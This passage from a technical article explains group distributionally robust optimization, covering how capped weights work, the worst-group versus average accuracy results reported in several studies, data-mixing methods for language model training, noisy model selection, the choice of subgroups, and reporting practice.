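Capping the group weights requires one change to the algorithm. After multiplying the weights, Zhang and colleagues replace them with the closest weights, in KL divergence, that respect the cap. This step is called projection onto the capped simplex. It sets every weight above the cap to the cap, then multiplies the remaining weights by a common factor so that all the weights sum to one. If this pushes another weight over the cap, the procedure is repeated.

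Suppose three groups have weights of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, and the cap is 0.4. The first pass gives 0.40, 0.56 and 0.04. The middle weight is now above the cap, so the second pass gives 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. Even with many groups, the passes take very little time compared with updating a neural network.

With a cap of 1/k, the algorithm can also draw examples from only k groups per step, choosing group i with probability kq_i, which the cap keeps from exceeding one. Each step takes less computation, but the bound on the total number of examples is slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues also built a data set with heterogeneous groups to verify the advantages of the top-k average in experiments.

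### Networks that fit all their training data

For large neural networks, changing the objective may have no effect. If a network fits every training example, the average and maximum training loss are both close to zero, and changing the group weights cannot improve the model.

Sagawa and colleagues found this on the bird photographs and on two other tasks, CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the model predicts hair colour from celebrity photographs, and blond men are the smallest group. In MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ordinary networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group. On new examples, their worst-group accuracy was 60.0% for the birds, 41.1% for CelebA and 65.7% for MultiNLI, and group DRO did about as badly.

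The objectives gave different results once the researchers kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by ending training early. The table gives accuracy on new examples from the worst group.

| Task and restriction | Average objective | Worst-case objective |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Birds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
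| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, so these gains reduced accuracy on the other groups only slightly. The reduction was small because a single network could fit all four groups well. Under the strong penalty, the model trained with group DRO correctly classified 97.5% of the training images in its worst bird group, compared with 35.7% for the model trained with the average objective.

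The benefit is smaller than the table shows for anyone starting from an unrestricted network, because the restrictions made the model trained on the average objective much worse on the rarest images. The improvement over the ordinary bird classifier's 60.0% is about 25 points.

### Where the other groups paid

Later benchmarks include harder cases. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared methods on five image datasets with 4 to 16 groups each. In its SpuCoSun dataset, the model classifies scenes into four types, and 98.5% of the training images of each type contain a matching object, such as sports equipment in recreational scenes. SpuCoAnimals similarly pairs animals with backgrounds. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy weighted by the groups' training shares.

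| Dataset | Groups | Average objective | Group DRO | Equal sampling of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 4 | 80.1 / 97.8 | 85.7 / 94.3 | 88.1 / 95.5 |
| CelebA | 4 | 78.7 / 83.4 | 89.4 / 91.4 | 88.6 / 91.1 |
| UrbanCars | 8 | 56.8 / 96.4 | 78.9 / 92.7 | 82.7 / 92.8 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 8 | 39.0 / 75.8 | 67.1 / 75.1 | 69.9 / 79.1 |
| SpuCoSun | 16 | 29.3 / 96.0 | 65.5 / 78.2 | 69.9 / 79.1 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on all five datasets. Average accuracy barely fell on SpuCoAnimals and rose on CelebA. The CelebA comparison favors group DRO, however, because Joshi and colleagues chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy. The ordinary CelebA model that Sagawa and colleagues trained had an average accuracy of 94.8%.

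On SpuCoSun, worst-group accuracy rose by 36 points while average accuracy fell by 18. The four common groups have 98.5% of the weight in that average, so their accuracy must have dropped from about 96% to about 78%. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on the reference mix. The twelve rare groups have 1.5% of the weight if groups are weighted by size, but three quarters of it if every group counts equally.

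The last column gives stronger evidence against using the maximum. Sampling every group equally often amounts to minimising the equally weighted average of the group losses, yet it gave better worst-group accuracy and better average accuracy than group DRO on every dataset except CelebA. (The paper reports identical scores for equal sampling on the last two datasets.) On SpuCoSun, Joshi and colleagues found that group DRO gave very different weights to equally large rare groups of the same class. They suggest that the model overfitted to one of them.

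Group DRO can also lower both average and worst-group accuracy when the model will serve groups that were not in training. A low worst-case loss on the training groups does not guarantee a low loss on new ones. In *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict star ratings from reviews, with each reviewer as a group, and tested them on new reviewers. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.9 points on Amazon reviews, 2.2 on IMDB and 3.8 on Yelp. Accuracy for the worst-served reviewer rose from 18% to 27% on Yelp but fell from 12% to 8% on Amazon and from 15% to 10.8% on IMDB.

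In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used group DRO to continue training image classifiers that had learned a misleading cue. They tested nine cases, each with four groups. Average accuracy, with the groups weighted equally, rose in all nine cases, by a mean of 6.6 points. Worst-group accuracy rose in eight cases, and its mean change over all nine was a gain of 26 points.

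One of those cases comes close to the uniformly mediocre model. The task was to classify a small square as dark or bright, and in 98% of the training images the brightness of the background indicated the correct answer. The starting model was almost perfect on the two common groups and almost always wrong on the two rare ones. After group DRO, accuracy was 50.3% in the worst group, which is about chance, and 61.3% on average over the four groups. Since no group was below 50.3%, the two common groups averaged at most 72.3%. Overall accuracy on the training mix therefore fell from about 98% to 72% or less.

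From the same starting model, a method that adds edited training images reached 88.3% in the worst group and 94.5% on average, with help from a second classifier trained on balanced data. A much better model by both measures was therefore possible, but group DRO did not find it with only eight training images in each rare group. The maximum in the objective does not itself explain group DRO's result.

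### Monitoring the weights

Since each weight depends on the sum of all past losses, a group whose loss rises temporarily keeps its extra weight afterwards. Chen and colleagues saw this when they used group DRO to divide a language model's training among mathematics, code and instruction-following. The loss on code jumped to about 30 times its usual level within a dozen steps. Code's weight rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until the end of training, although code was no longer the worst domain.

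Group DRO had two other faults here. Noise kept changing which domain was worst, because the gap between the two worst domains was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise in 54% of the steps outside the spike. With raw losses, it also allocated the whole budget to code.

In November 2026 they proposed a method called RDS-MOPD, which repairs each fault separately:

- To avoid reacting to noise, it begins with shares based on how quickly each domain is improving and how much room it has left. If the differences between domains are within the estimated noise, these starting shares stay close to equal.
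- To limit spikes, it clips each new loss to within a fixed factor of the median of recent losses. It also recalculates the starting shares at every update instead of building on the previous weights. A brief spike then has a small effect that dies away, while a lasting change gets through after a short delay.
- To avoid favouring domains whose losses are naturally large, it compares each domain with its own lowest loss so far. It then multiplies the domain's starting share by exp(η × excess) and rescales, where the excess is the logarithm of the current loss divided by the lowest, up to a cap.

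Under the last rule, a domain whose loss fell to 0.010 and then rose to 0.015 has an excess of 0.41, while a domain whose current loss of 0.030 is its lowest so far has an excess of zero. Unlike ProMix, the method needs no reference model, but it gives no extra protection to a domain on which the model never improved.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a model with three billion parameters, using two benchmarks per domain and three training runs. The table shows the average of the two benchmark scores in each domain. D³-MOPD and Open-MOPD are competing methods that adapt the training without a worst-case objective.

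| Method | Mathematics | Code | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mix | 23.3 | 21.4 | 46.7 |
| Group DRO | 24.3 | 22.7 | 48.7 |
| D³-MOPD | 24.8 | 22.6 | 48.8 |
| Open-MOPD | 24.7 | 22.4 | 49.0 |
| RDS-MOPD | 26.4 | 23.4 | 48.9 |

Despite its faults, group DRO beat the fixed mix in all three domains, so it did not make two domains worse to improve the third. RDS-MOPD did best on mathematics and code.

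The method's advantage seems to come mainly from handling noise. Switching off the noise repair lowered the mean of the six benchmark scores by 0.6 points, and switching off the spike repair lowered it by 0.3. Switching off the third repair, which protects the worst domain, hardly changed the mean, as one instruction-following score rose by a point and the other five scores fell by between 0.1 and 0.5. Each of these variants had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be chance. When the researchers replayed a recorded run, the third repair moved the budget as intended, giving the domain that had slipped furthest 38% of it instead of 28%.

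The calculations behind RDS-MOPD took 0.04 milliseconds per training step, compared with about 750 seconds for the whole step. Any developer can log each group's loss, its lowest loss so far and its weight without noticeably slowing training. A weight that stays high after the loss has returned to normal points to a locked-in spike. If the worst group keeps changing while the difference in loss between it and the next-worst group is within the noise, the step size is probably too large or the batches too small.

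### Choosing between trained models

Training with different settings produces many candidate models, and Joshi and colleagues found that poor settings could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70 points. Developers often keep the candidate with the best worst-group result on validation data, but that result can be very noisy. In most of Delzer and Bender's cases, each rare group had two validation images, so its measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On one task, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the correct group labels and 40.8% with labels from an automatic method, even though the automatic labels were right for only 20% of the images in one rare group. Better labels should not make a model worse, so chance probably played a large part in the selection.

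The problem remains with larger samples. Suppose a developer measures models A and B on 1,000 people per group. A has a true loss of 0.30 on all ten groups, but its highest measured loss will average about 0.322. Only one of B's groups has a true loss near B's maximum, so B's highest measured loss will average 0.320. B will therefore rank first slightly more than half the time, even though A has the lower true maximum.

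Liu and colleagues borrowed a score from search engines, discounted cumulative gain, which makes selection depend on several badly served groups. It sorts the group losses from largest to smallest and computes

(largest loss)/log₂ 2 + (second-largest loss)/log₂ 3 + … + (k-th largest loss)/log₂(k + 1).

This is a weighted ranking of group losses that stops after k groups, with weights of 1, 0.63, 0.5, 0.43 and so on. In the ten-group example, it puts B ahead of A for any k from 2 to 10. Model C, which has a loss of 0.80 on group 10 and 0.05 elsewhere, moves ahead of A at k = 6, compared with k = 4 under the top-k average.

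When there are hundreds of groups, neighbouring ranks get almost the same weight, so Liu and colleagues also apply the formula to percentiles, using the worst group, the group at the first percentile, the group at the second, and so on up to a cutoff.

To test the scores, they trained 16 candidate models for each of the three collections of reviews and ranked them by each of several validation scores. They then compared each ranking with the models' ranking by worst-group accuracy on the test reviewers. The validation and test sets each had more than 1,300 reviewers for Amazon and more than 500 for IMDB and Yelp, with no reviewer in both. The table gives the distance between the two rankings, where zero means they agree exactly.

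| Validation score | Amazon | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group | 27.0 | 14.5 | 15.3 |
| Average | 27.0 | 15.9 | 12.9 |
| Group at the 10th percentile | 23.5 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Discounted score, percentiles 0 to 10 | 20.4 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| Discounted score, percentiles 0 to 50 | 24.0 | 15.0 | 12.2 |

Two random orderings of 16 models are typically about 26 apart, so on Amazon, choosing by the worst validation reviewer was no better than choosing at random, even for helping the worst test reviewer. With the right cutoff, the discounted scores did better on all three collections, but the best cutoff differed by collection, and Liu and colleagues have no rule for setting it.

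The discounted scores also produced few ties. But more than a third of the candidates had identical worst-group accuracies, because accuracy on a reviewer with 75 reviews can only be a multiple of 1/75.

The same idea can guide training. Liu and colleagues ranked the groups after each pass through the data and gave more weight to those that ranked worse, with weights that decreased with the logarithm of rank. Compared with ordinary training, the version that upweighted only misclassified reviews raised accuracy for the worst test reviewer by 3 to 10 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points.

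### The choice of groups can reverse the benefit

All of these methods assume that the groups capture the cause of the failure. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) starts from a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex did not help. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and heart-monitor wires as signs of disease, and that these were more common in one sex. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the difference in performance between the sexes disappeared.

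Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets of images and text. In their X-ray version, a pacemaker is a misleading sign of disease, and this pattern holds in 95% of images for one sex and 80% for the other. They trained models on many groupings and tested them on balanced data. The table averages results for group DRO and equal sampling. The "affected attribute" is the one where the gap appears, such as sex, and the "misleading attribute" is the one that causes it, such as the pacemaker.

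| Groups used in training | Accuracy for the worse-served side of the affected attribute | Gap between the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Affected attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Label and affected attribute | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Label and misleading attribute | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Label and both attributes | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

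Grouping by sex, the obvious response to a gap between the sexes, did slightly worse than doing nothing and about as badly as random groups. These small drops are within the variation between runs, but the gains from grouping by label and misleading attribute are much larger. Reweighting the sexes doesn't change how often a pacemaker accompanies disease within each sex, so the model can still rely on the pacemaker. Giving more weight to sick patients without pacemakers increases the model's loss when it relies on that shortcut.

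Alloula and colleagues knew the cause of the gap because they had built it into the data, and they studied only this kind of bias. A developer with a real gap has to look for the cause first, for example by examining the model's errors. It is still right to evaluate the model by sex, whatever groups the developer uses in training. Choosing the right attribute matters more than labelling it precisely, since performance began to suffer only when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, and even then the models did better than those trained the ordinary way.

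### What to report

A reader can check a developer's choice only if the report gives more than one summary number. It should include:

- The loss on every group, with a confidence interval and the number of training and test examples. If A and B have losses of 0.30 and 0.32 on group 10, the developer needs about 4,100 test people per model before a measured difference of that size is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.
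- The average loss, weighted by group size and equally. On SpuCoSun, the size-weighted average says almost nothing about the twelve rare groups.
- The maximum loss, measured without the bias from picking the unluckiest group. The developer can find the worst group on one half of the test data and measure its loss on the other half.
- A top-k curve, which plots the mean of the k largest group losses for every k from 1 to m. For A and B, it would show that A wins only at k = 1.
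- The final group weights and a plot of how they changed during training. If one group has nearly all the weight, the developer has in effect trained the model for that group alone.
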